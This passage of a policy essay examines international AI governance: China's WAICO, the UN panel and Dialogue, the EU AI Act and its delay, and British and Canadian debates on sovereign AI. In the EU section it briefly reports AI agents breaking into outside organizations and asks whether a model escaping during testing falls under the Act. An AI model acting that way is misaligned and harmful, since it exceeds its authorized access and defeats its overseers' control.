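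The Initiative created no duties for anyone. In July 2025, at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, the Chinese government published a more practical plan. The *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) covers computing infrastructure, shared data, technical standards, safety testing and help for developing countries.

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same conference. He warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. For nearly a year, no country formally announced that it would join, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Then, on July 16, 2026, China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement. Fudan University's *Assistant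 Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures two weeks later, and by November WAICO had 38 members.

*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists the first 37 countries. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran. The list includes no G7 or EU members, nor India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia or Singapore.

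WAICO will have a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, at least two-thirds of the members must attend a Council session, and they should decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. With 38 members, a session would need 26, and 18 votes would be enough if all 26 voted. China would therefore have no formal veto, but it would have plenty of informal influence as the host and by far the most advanced AI developer in the group. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so a few early members could choose the staff and procedures before most of the signatories had joined.

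It is less clear what the Council will have to decide. WAICO looks more like a development agency than a regulator. In July 2026, Xinhua described three tasks for it: helping countries build their AI skills and capacity, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. Xinhua also said that membership would not put unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development or stop it from working with others.

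The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on November 6, 2026. Three days later a Foreign Ministry spokesperson told reporters that China was the first country to ratify, according to Xinhua. WAICO was still being set up then and needed at least two more ratifications.

### What the 2026 Shanghai conference added

The signing took place on the eve of the 2026 World AI Conference, which Xi opened in person for the first time. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations attended. Tanner and colleagues report that China's economic planning agency released a collection of successful AI uses from more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security. Neither document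 limits what anyone may build, so the WAICO agreement was the conference's main contribution to international rules.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative. But in 2023 China had supported creating an institution through the UN, and WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Chinese officials say WAICO will help the UN do its work. It could also take on some of that work, in a forum where the United States and its closest allies are absent.

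### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

Meanwhile, the UN was setting up two bodies of its own. In September 2024, member states had agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create them, and the General Assembly settled the details on August 26, 2025. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations.

The first body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), they review existing research and publish an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The second body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Its two co-chairs write a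 summary. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, and neither can make rules.

The Assembly adopted this arrangement without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on appointing the panel. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to a Russian nominee, who it said had close links to the Russian state. The EU, Britain, Canada and South Korea welcomed the panel.

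The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The panel presented its first report, which Tanner and colleagues summarize. The report found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also found that methods for reliably controlling AI agents are falling behind what the agents can do. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence.

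The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the Dialogue's co-chairs saw views converging. Participants broadly agreed that:

- AI has great promise, but its opportunities must be weighed against its risks, and countries need the capacity to use it as well as access to it;
- gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI;
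- human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Hardly any government would dispute these points, and the points don't commit governments to do anything. Civil society groups had asked for much more. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says they wanted "red lines", including bans on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes chemical or biological weapons more dangerous. The four areas include no such bans.

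Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, still see the Dialogue as a rare opportunity for cooperation as other avenues close. Its second meeting may show whether they are right. It is scheduled for May 3 and 4, 2027, in New York, with co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which is harder than summarizing a discussion. The Assembly has not yet decided whether the Dialogue will continue after that meeting.

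### Why the United States objected

In February the American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She said the UN should not try to regulate or stifle "technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". This is unusually direct evidence that American officials use competition as a reason to oppose international AI governance.

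Fear of falling behind is a weak reason to vote against the panel, because the panel only reviews existing research and cannot regulate or stifle anything. China also has access to the same reports as everyone else. The representative could have feared that the panel's findings would later support real restrictions, but nobody had proposed such rules.

A general dislike of the UN's expansion explains the vote at least as well. The representative also told the organization to return to its "core missions" of peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The United States had shown the same attitude in an unrelated dispute the previous August. It alone opposed a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, calling the text duplicative, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. At that meeting, it let the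 resolution on the AI panel and Dialogue pass without a vote. Its public position on AI hardened within weeks, when Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that he rejected centralized control of AI. He spoke the day before the Dialogue's official launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

Kratsios repeated the objection in New Delhi eight days after the panel vote. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States still endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so he was apparently rejecting central institutions rather than every joint statement.

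### Whether China gained from the American position

The United States sent a White House adviser to Geneva, who spoke about economic growth and the adoption of AI. Unlike China, it did not try to lead. If American reluctance made room for Chinese influence, the UN's decisions should show some sign of it.

The emphasis on capacity-building is the most likely sign of China's influence. China had asked for it in 2023, and in February 2026 its representative urged the panel to make it a "core issue". In Geneva its ambassador spoke about the gap between rich and poor countries, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Two of the four areas of convergence mention capacity. But developing countries have their own reasons to want capacity-building. As Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?*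 (2026) points out, advanced chips and computing power are mostly in the United States and China, so nearly every other country is asking those two for access.

China had also put capacity-building, its main theme, on the UN's agenda while the United States was still fully engaged. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping developing countries build capacity. Both passed without a vote, and each country supported the other's resolution.

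China has had less success with demands that would hurt the United States. Neither the 2025 resolution nor the four areas of convergence includes criticism of chip controls. The selection of panel members also gave China little advantage, because no nationality could have more than two members.

WAICO, a new organization with a headquarters, a founding treaty and 38 signatories, is China's most concrete gain. American diplomats might have talked some of those countries out of joining by offering an alternative, though this is hard to judge because many members, such as Russia, Cuba and Laos, would probably have joined anyway. Participants in a policy dialogue that Tanner and colleagues describe called the organization more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said it had few African participants, which is wrong or at least out of date, since ten of the first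 29 signatories were African. So far China has gained goodwill and an organization, but no international rule that other countries would have refused under a more active United States.

### Two readings of China's conduct

The favorable reading is that China is sincere. Its main requests have hardly changed since 2023: more help for developing countries, a central role for the UN, open technology and human control of AI. It signed the Bletchley declaration, has regulated generative AI at home since 2023 and supported the UN panel. Chinese companies also release many of their models for free, and some participants in the policy dialogue thought these releases had built more capacity in other countries than Chinese diplomacy had. This fits the evidence that the Chinese state is not racing toward superintelligence.

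China's consistency may reflect a stable interest more than generosity. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it gains from a norm against export controls. Because it has cheap open models, it also gains when poorer countries adopt AI quickly.

On the less favorable reading, China uses cooperative language to gain power over the rules. Davutoğlu's *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* argues that China wants to be a rule-maker and to make its state-led approach respectable abroad, while the party keeps tight control of AI at home. Chinese officials have been fairly open about wanting to shape the rules. According to Global Times, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that the 2023 Initiative "draws up blueprints" for international rule-making. SESEC reported that within weeks of the Initiative's publication, Gao Lin, an official at China's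 internet regulator, proposed using it to guide the development of standards and promoting it in international exchanges.

Davutoğlu also thinks it was no coincidence that China published its 2025 plan days after the American AI Action Plan. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Trump had ordered his plan in January with a 180-day deadline and China had scheduled its conference well in advance.

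The two readings are largely compatible, since a government can believe in its proposals and also want the influence they bring. They differ over what China would do if a rule began to harm its interests. China's record on military AI is poor. In 2023 it asked major countries to be "prudent and responsible", yet it has declined to endorse the last two declarations on responsible military AI. Nobody has yet asked it to accept a global rule on civilian AI that would require a significant sacrifice. WAICO could eventually provide a test, if its members ever outvote China, its host, and China has to choose whether to comply.

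### Competing over the rules themselves

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, conclude that the United States should compete with China in international forums on AI. They argue that AI standards are still unsettled, and that the country that sets them can strengthen its technological lead and give its companies an edge abroad. They expect the spread of Chinese standards to lower barriers for Chinese exporters and raise costs for American ones. They accept that China's diplomacy may be "more performative than substantive", but think it earns China goodwill either way.

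Their argument depends on the content of Chinese rules. In China, developers must complete registration and review before offering a service to the public. Wong and Fedasiuk describe a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank that includes a category for "sensitive politics", covering subjects such as territorial claims and major national policies. If another government copied this approach and required every chatbot to pass a test on politically sensitive subjects, a Chinese company would already have the staff and filters for it, while an American company would have to build a special version and explain at home why it was censoring answers.

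That is a real danger, but the UN and WAICO probably wouldn't be the cause. Neither UN body can require registration or content tests, and Chinese officials say that WAICO won't impose unnecessary constraints on its members. A government that wants to censor chatbots can copy Chinese rules without joining any organization. Chinese technology also spreads through low prices and training. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes trainees from Indonesia and Laos learning industrial automation, and the Chinese perspective on AI, at a college near Shanghai. It also describes a center in Burkina Faso that teaches digital skills with American sponsorship. American diplomats in Geneva can do little to stop governments from copying Chinese rules or to slow the spread of Chinese technology.

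Wong and Fedasiuk have much the same worry as the Trump administration, but while Kratsios rejects global governance to protect American AI, they recommend taking part in it for the same purpose. They still bring the race frame into rule-making, because they judge a standard partly by which country gains from writing it. This makes sense for technical standards that favor one country's products, but much less sense for something like a common format for reporting AI accidents, which would help both countries no matter who drafted it. An official who saw every Chinese proposal as a gain for China might oppose a useful one.

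Rival states can agree on rules even while competing to shape them. In June 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft space treaty to the UN. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet one covered all of outer space. The United States accepted the wider scope, and the Outer Space Treaty was ready by the end of the year. The two AI resolutions of 2024 followed a milder version of this pattern. In both 1966 and 2024, the rivals brought their proposals to the UN, where other states could support both or push for a compromise.

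Since 2025, China and the United States have mostly been building separate groups. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths.

| Body | Members | What it does | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Reviews evidence without recommending policy | Voted against | Supports it |
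| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Holds a short annual meeting and publishes a summary | Sent an adviser | Sent its ambassador |
| WAICO | 38 signatories | Plans training, joint research and technology matching | Not a member | Founder and host |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | Coordinates supply chains | Founder and leader | Not a member |

Some participants in the policy dialogue feared that WAICO and Pax Silica would divide discussions of AI governance into two camps. They also thought the two powers might split over standards for AI agents. Countries can belong to both groups, as Kazakhstan does. Neither group has adopted any limits on AI, so they do not yet have rival sets of rules.

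If the United States followed Wong and Fedasiuk's advice and returned to the UN in earnest, it and China would at least be arguing over the same texts. A common standard would then be more likely, but it might still be weak. American diplomats took a full part in the September 2026 talks on autonomous weapons and used them to remove safeguards.

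## The European Union's AI Act as a test of influence without leading companies

The EU builds few of the world's leading AI models, but in 2024 it adopted the first comprehensive AI law of any major jurisdiction. The AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score borrowers. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can do many different tasks. If foreign companies and governments have followed the Act, a state does not need to lead in AI to influence norms. But the EU has since delayed the high-risk requirements, and supporters of the participation argument can cite the delay as a sign that influence without an industry doesn't last.

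Some EU policymakers saw lawmaking itself as a contest. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* describes talk of a "race to regulate AI", based on the belief that the first major government to pass an AI law would set the standard for everyone else.

### How a large market can set rules for foreign companies

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this kind of influence the "Brussels effect", after the city where the main EU institutions sit. A company that wants to sell to the EU's roughly 450 million people must follow EU rules there. If making a separate version for other markets would cost more than it saved, the company follows EU rules everywhere. Scholars call this the de facto effect. The de jure effect occurs when other governments write similar laws, perhaps because their exporters already comply with EU rules.

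Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, list the conditions that make a de facto effect more likely:

- the market is large, and multinational companies serve much of it;
- the rules are stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise there is nothing to spread;
- regulators have the skill to write workable rules and enforce them;
- customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product dearer or less capable;
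- making a separate version for other markets is expensive.

They tentatively predicted both effects for parts of the Act, which was then only a proposal. They also thought developers of the largest models might build in some EU requirements, so that products based on those models would comply by default.

The Act applies directly to some foreign organizations. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) gives the example of an AI system in Lagos that may fall under the Act because a European lender relies on a credit score it generated. An African company that the Act does not cover may still have to produce evidence about its data and testing if a European customer asks for it.

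The condition about separate versions is the most doubtful one for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a dispute about it. One view is that AI differs from data protection. Companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. An AI company, however, can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full risk assessments, at little extra cost. The opposing view is that the EU's safety measures for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so adapting them to each market would be expensive.

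Both sides can be right about different rules. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, users in India and Brazil get the safer model too. The documents the developer prepares for European customers help users in those countries much less.

### Which developers accepted the EU's rules

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. Those whose models carry "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce severe dangers. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Thirteen independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to help companies meet these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

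In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral AI from France. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went far beyond the Act (Kroet, 2025). Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Zhipu are not on the list, although Zhipu had signed the Seoul safety commitments.

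Most of the leading American developers therefore accepted a European code that their own government had criticized, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. This is good evidence against the claim that only states with leading companies shape norms, but weaker evidence that the EU changed what the companies do. They gave up little by signing, because they had to obey the Act anyway and expected less scrutiny and smaller fines in return. Several had also made similar promises in Seoul, so they were already doing some of the work the code covered.

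Making a developer do something it would rather not do is a harder test of the EU's influence. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff at the time.

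The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the autumn, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their AI agents broke into outside organizations. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, how they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes. The record shows that American companies are accountable to the EU, but it does not yet show that the EU can stop them, since by early December there was no public sign that the Commission had fined a developer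 or restricted a model.

### Which governments followed

Schwab and colleagues compared the rules for general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one. By July 2026, only the EU and South Korea had binding, economy-wide laws that required model providers to assess serious risks. Korea's law, like the EU's, covers models based on their capability or official designation. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had bills that would impose duties on providers, but had passed none of them. Japan relied on non-binding texts, and South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

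CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the country that most clearly copied the Act, with two AI laws that echo it, but quotes doubts about whether Peru can enforce them. Schwab and colleagues found that Peru has only prohibitions for general-purpose models, with no duties to assess or test. CEPA also lists Canada and Brazil as drafting similar laws, but Canada's bill died in January 2025 when Parliament was suspended.

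Seventeen of the 20 jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or something close to it, and Schwab and colleagues trace that legal category to the Act. They acknowledge that they built their comparison partly from the Act's concepts, which makes the EU look more complete and could make other countries look more like imitators than they are. Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) discusses another view of the Act's influence, in which the Act is one of several approaches that governments compare and learn from. That view fits the record better than the idea of the Act as a global standard, because other governments have borrowed its vocabulary much more often than its binding duties.

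The US federal government rejects the European approach, but some of it may be reaching American law through companies. Anthropic's 2026 safety bill used the same computing threshold as the Act, while California's law uses one ten times higher. The bill's match with the Act could be a coincidence, since lawmakers tend to pick round numbers, but a company that already tracks which of its models cross the European threshold would find it convenient to have the same one in American law.

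### From setting rules to catching up

In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness for the European Commission. The report warned that excessive regulation can hinder EU companies "compared to other blocs" (quoted in Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). A year later, Draghi wanted to pause the high-risk rules. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, which supports that view, notes that American companies produced 40 large models in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and EU companies three.

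The Commission used race language too. On February 11, 2025, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the Paris summit that "the AI race is far from over" and that global leadership was "still up for grabs". She announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI. The same day, the Commission adopted a work program that listed its proposed AI liability directive for withdrawal.

The directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission said it did not foresee agreement on the text. That was plausible, since the EU had already extended its product liability law to software in 2024 and many governments saw little need for a second law. JD Vance attacked European regulation in Paris the same day, too late to explain a decision already in the program.

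On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act. It wanted the high-risk duties to start only after it had confirmed that technical standards or other compliance tools were ready, with final deadlines in case they were late. The member states and the European Parliament made those deadlines the fixed start dates. Parliament approved the AI amendments on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council of the EU approved them on June 29. They took effect on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before most of the high-risk duties had been due to start.

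| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
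| Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

The amendments rolled back almost nothing already in force, though an independent guide to the law, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, goes too far in saying that they rolled back nothing. Since February 2025 companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and they now need only take measures to support such learning. The amendments also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's direct reach and into the separate rules for machines. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly gave the EU more time.

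### Why the EU delayed the high-risk duties

The official reason for the delay is that the rules were not ready to apply. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the legislators' reasoning, the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise companies. The standards define, for example, what counts as an adequate accuracy test, and a company that follows them can presume that it complies with the law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the first standard came out only in October 2026. Some delay would therefore have been hard to avoid, regardless of what anyone thought about an AI race.

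Missing standards don't explain the whole package, however. There are no standards for general-purpose models either, and the Commission has not requested any, yet the duties for those models started on time, with the code of practice as a substitute. The package also weakens the duty to train staff, which has nothing to do with standards. And because legislators fixed the dates, companies would get the full delay even if the standards arrived early.

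Fear of falling behind helps explain why a delay became part of a wider deregulation program. Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026) calls "fear of missing out" on AI a major force behind the Commission's change of approach. This fear predates Trump's second term, since Draghi's report came out two months before his election. The EU does trail the US in investment. *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot* (Fattahi, 2025) puts 2024 AI investment in the EU at €19 billion, about a sixth of the American total.

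But the omnibus was a poor way to close that gap. By the Commission's estimate, its proposed changes to the Act would save at most €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, or about 2% of the EU's AI investment in 2024. More than half of that saving came from the weaker training duty. The estimate leaves out products that companies might delay or abandon because of the rules, so the benefit could be larger. The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America* cites a 2024 paper in which Bradford disputes that regulation is what holds Europe back. She puts more weight on fragmented markets, scarce risk capital and Europe's difficulty attracting talent.

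The EU kept model developers' duties on schedule, and its delay mostly helps companies that build or use AI for particular tasks, such as hiring. A government mainly worried about a race to build the best models would have relieved model developers first. The EU's choice suggests that European officials worried more about slow adoption and general competitiveness than about losing that race.

Industry got some of what it asked for. Business groups wanted to delay the high-risk duties, while campaign groups mostly opposed a delay. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, proposed the same fixed dates the legislators chose. It also wanted to extend the Commission's six-month grace period for marking AI-generated content to a year, but the legislators cut it to four months. Campaigners asked the legislators to restore a registration duty that the Commission had wanted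 to drop, and the Council and Parliament's committees backed a simplified version. Lobbyists seem to have succeeded most easily where the missing standards already gave legislators a reason to agree.

*The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, says that the EU acted under pressure from the United States and American technology companies. The United States did apply pressure. According to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that the omnibus did not go far enough and that relief from steel and aluminum tariffs would depend on further digital reforms. His complaint also suggests that the EU had not simply done what Washington wanted. The duties that fall most directly on America's leading developers survived, and legislators added two bans. American pressure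 may have made European officials more willing to delay, but the missing standards explain the details of the law better.

### Whether European AI companies would have protected the Act

Supporters of the participation argument can reply that Europe retreated because it lacked its own companies and computing capacity. Perugini, in *Europe's regulatory double bind*, argues that Europe loses regulatory sovereignty whether it enforces its rules or retreats from them. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) points out that the EU depends far more on American digital services than the United States does on European ones. But it sees implementing the Act as a way to reduce that dependence, and warns that postponement would weaken the Brussels effect.

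The reply is strongest on enforcement. If the Commission ordered an American developer to withdraw its best model, European hospitals, banks and software companies that relied on it would have to switch to something worse, and would complain to their own governments. Knowing this, the developer might refuse to change the model. Developers can also choose to withhold models, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept a new model out of the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. A good European substitute would make the Commission's threat to order a withdrawal more believable.

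The reply explains the omnibus less well. A European rival to OpenAI would not have sped up the technical standards. It would not have removed Lutnick's leverage either, because he was threatening steel and aluminum exports.

Some European AI companies have also opposed the Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on the largest models with codes of conduct. At the time, France had high hopes for the startup Mistral, and Germany for Aleph Alpha. In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive joined the heads of Airbus, ASML and other large European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. If Europe had more leading developers, it might therefore have had more power to enforce strict rules but been less willing to write them. The United States, which has the world's strongest AI companies, has no comparable federal law.

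Europe needs enough expertise to check what companies tell it. According to Uuk's newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, a group of organizations and researchers urged EU leaders in November 2026 to enforce the Act fully and to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. Checking these claims would require skilled staff and access to computing power, but not a European company at the frontier.

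The EU has also renewed its push for an international AI pact after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized by Uuk. EU officials now warn that fierce competition leads companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing. In Paris in 2025, von der Leyen had cited the race as a reason for Europe to move faster.

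## Whether Britain, Canada and other middle powers need their own AI to be heard

The EU can get foreign AI companies to accept its rules because its market is large. Britain has only about 69 million people and Canada about 41 million, so companies could more easily do without their markets. Some advisers and politicians have concluded that countries of this size need their own AI to influence how the world governs it.

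### The case for taking part

In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which a minister had commissioned, the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". He thought it might need national champions at the frontier of AI by the end of the decade. These companies, he argued, would bring in money and give Britain "influence on future AI's values, safety and governance". He reasoned that whoever decides how AI systems operate will have huge influence over other people's lives, and a country without leading companies would leave those decisions to foreigners.

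He admitted that investors alone would not fund a challenger to the leading companies in the next two or three years. He wanted the state to step in, as Japan's industry ministry did in the 1960s, through a new unit called UK Sovereign AI. Sovereign AI means models, computing capacity or data that a state controls or can rely on without another state's permission. The unit would invest in companies and help them get data and computing power, in exchange for a British say in governing frontier AI. The UK government accepted his recommendation to expand its sovereign computing capacity at least 20-fold by 2030. The Bennett School (2026) describes similar strategies in South Korea and the EU.

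The best-known slogan in this debate comes from Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers must act together "because if we're not at the table, we're on ..." (Carney 2026, *Davos 2026*). On AI, he said Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies. He warned that the world would be poorer if every country tried to build everything itself. But he thought some self-reliance mattered for diplomacy, because a country that others can easily punish cannot safely take principled positions.

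Events soon gave him some support. Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version, though it later lifted the restrictions. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) conclude that much of the world's access to frontier AI depends on the whims of the US government.

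That is a good reason to worry about supply. It does not yet explain how building AI would give a country a say in international rules. There are at least four ways it might:

- people who build advanced AI learn where it is dangerous, so their government can write better proposals and spot weak ones;
- a country that controls something others need can threaten to withhold it;
- a product that people use everywhere spreads its makers' choices, such as which requests it refuses;
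- a country with an advanced AI project can offer to limit it if others limit theirs.

### Britain's expertise

Britain has gained a lot of AI expertise without owning a leading developer. Google DeepMind is based in London, and Clifford counts it as a local success, but Google has owned it since 2014. In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into a team that became the AI Security Institute. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before release.

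Britain's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. AI safety nonprofits around the world use its testing tools, and it has recruited top technical people despite paying less than companies do. One of its aims is to shape global policymaking, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, which suggests that it has had some success. But it has mostly influenced how people test AI, and has not produced a rule that obliges anyone to act on the results.

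The UK's AI Security Institute also has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. On September 25, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The White House apparently had a part in the decision. On October 11, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited a report in *The Telegraph* that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models but had now changed its mind. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as delicate, because it keeps Britain in touch with the leading powers while calls for regulation grow louder.

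Supporters of a British champion can say this proves their point, since no American president could stop British officials from testing a British model. But those officials would still need access to American and Chinese models, which would probably remain more dangerous. Parliament could deal with part of the problem much more cheaply by making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Such a law would be riskier for Britain than for the EU, because a developer would lose less by leaving Britain.

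Open models, which anyone can download, are a partial substitute when companies refuse access. The institute found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber abilities as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. British testers could therefore study most abilities even if the US government blocked their access again, but about half a year late. By then, criminals might already be using those abilities.

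They would also miss models that companies do not release. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, points out that the most capable models are often unreleased, and urges Canada and the EU to jointly demand visibility into them. Neither would have to build a frontier model to do this, but both would need staff who could understand what they were shown.

### Dutch machines and American rules

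If control of a scarce product brought influence, the Netherlands should have plenty. The Dutch company ASML makes nearly all of the world's lithography machines, which print microscopic circuits onto silicon. Taiwan's TSMC needs them to make its chips, which account for about 92% of the world's most advanced.

So far, the United States has made more use of the Dutch near-monopoly than the Netherlands has, and the main AI rule to come out of it is one that Americans wanted. ASML's machines contain critical American parts. According to oiip, American officials threatened to cut off those parts to press the Dutch government into refusing export licenses for China, ASML's largest market as of 2025. The United States also extended its export rules to foreign products with no obvious American content. In May 2026, members of Congress proposed a law that would require allies to follow American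 export controls.
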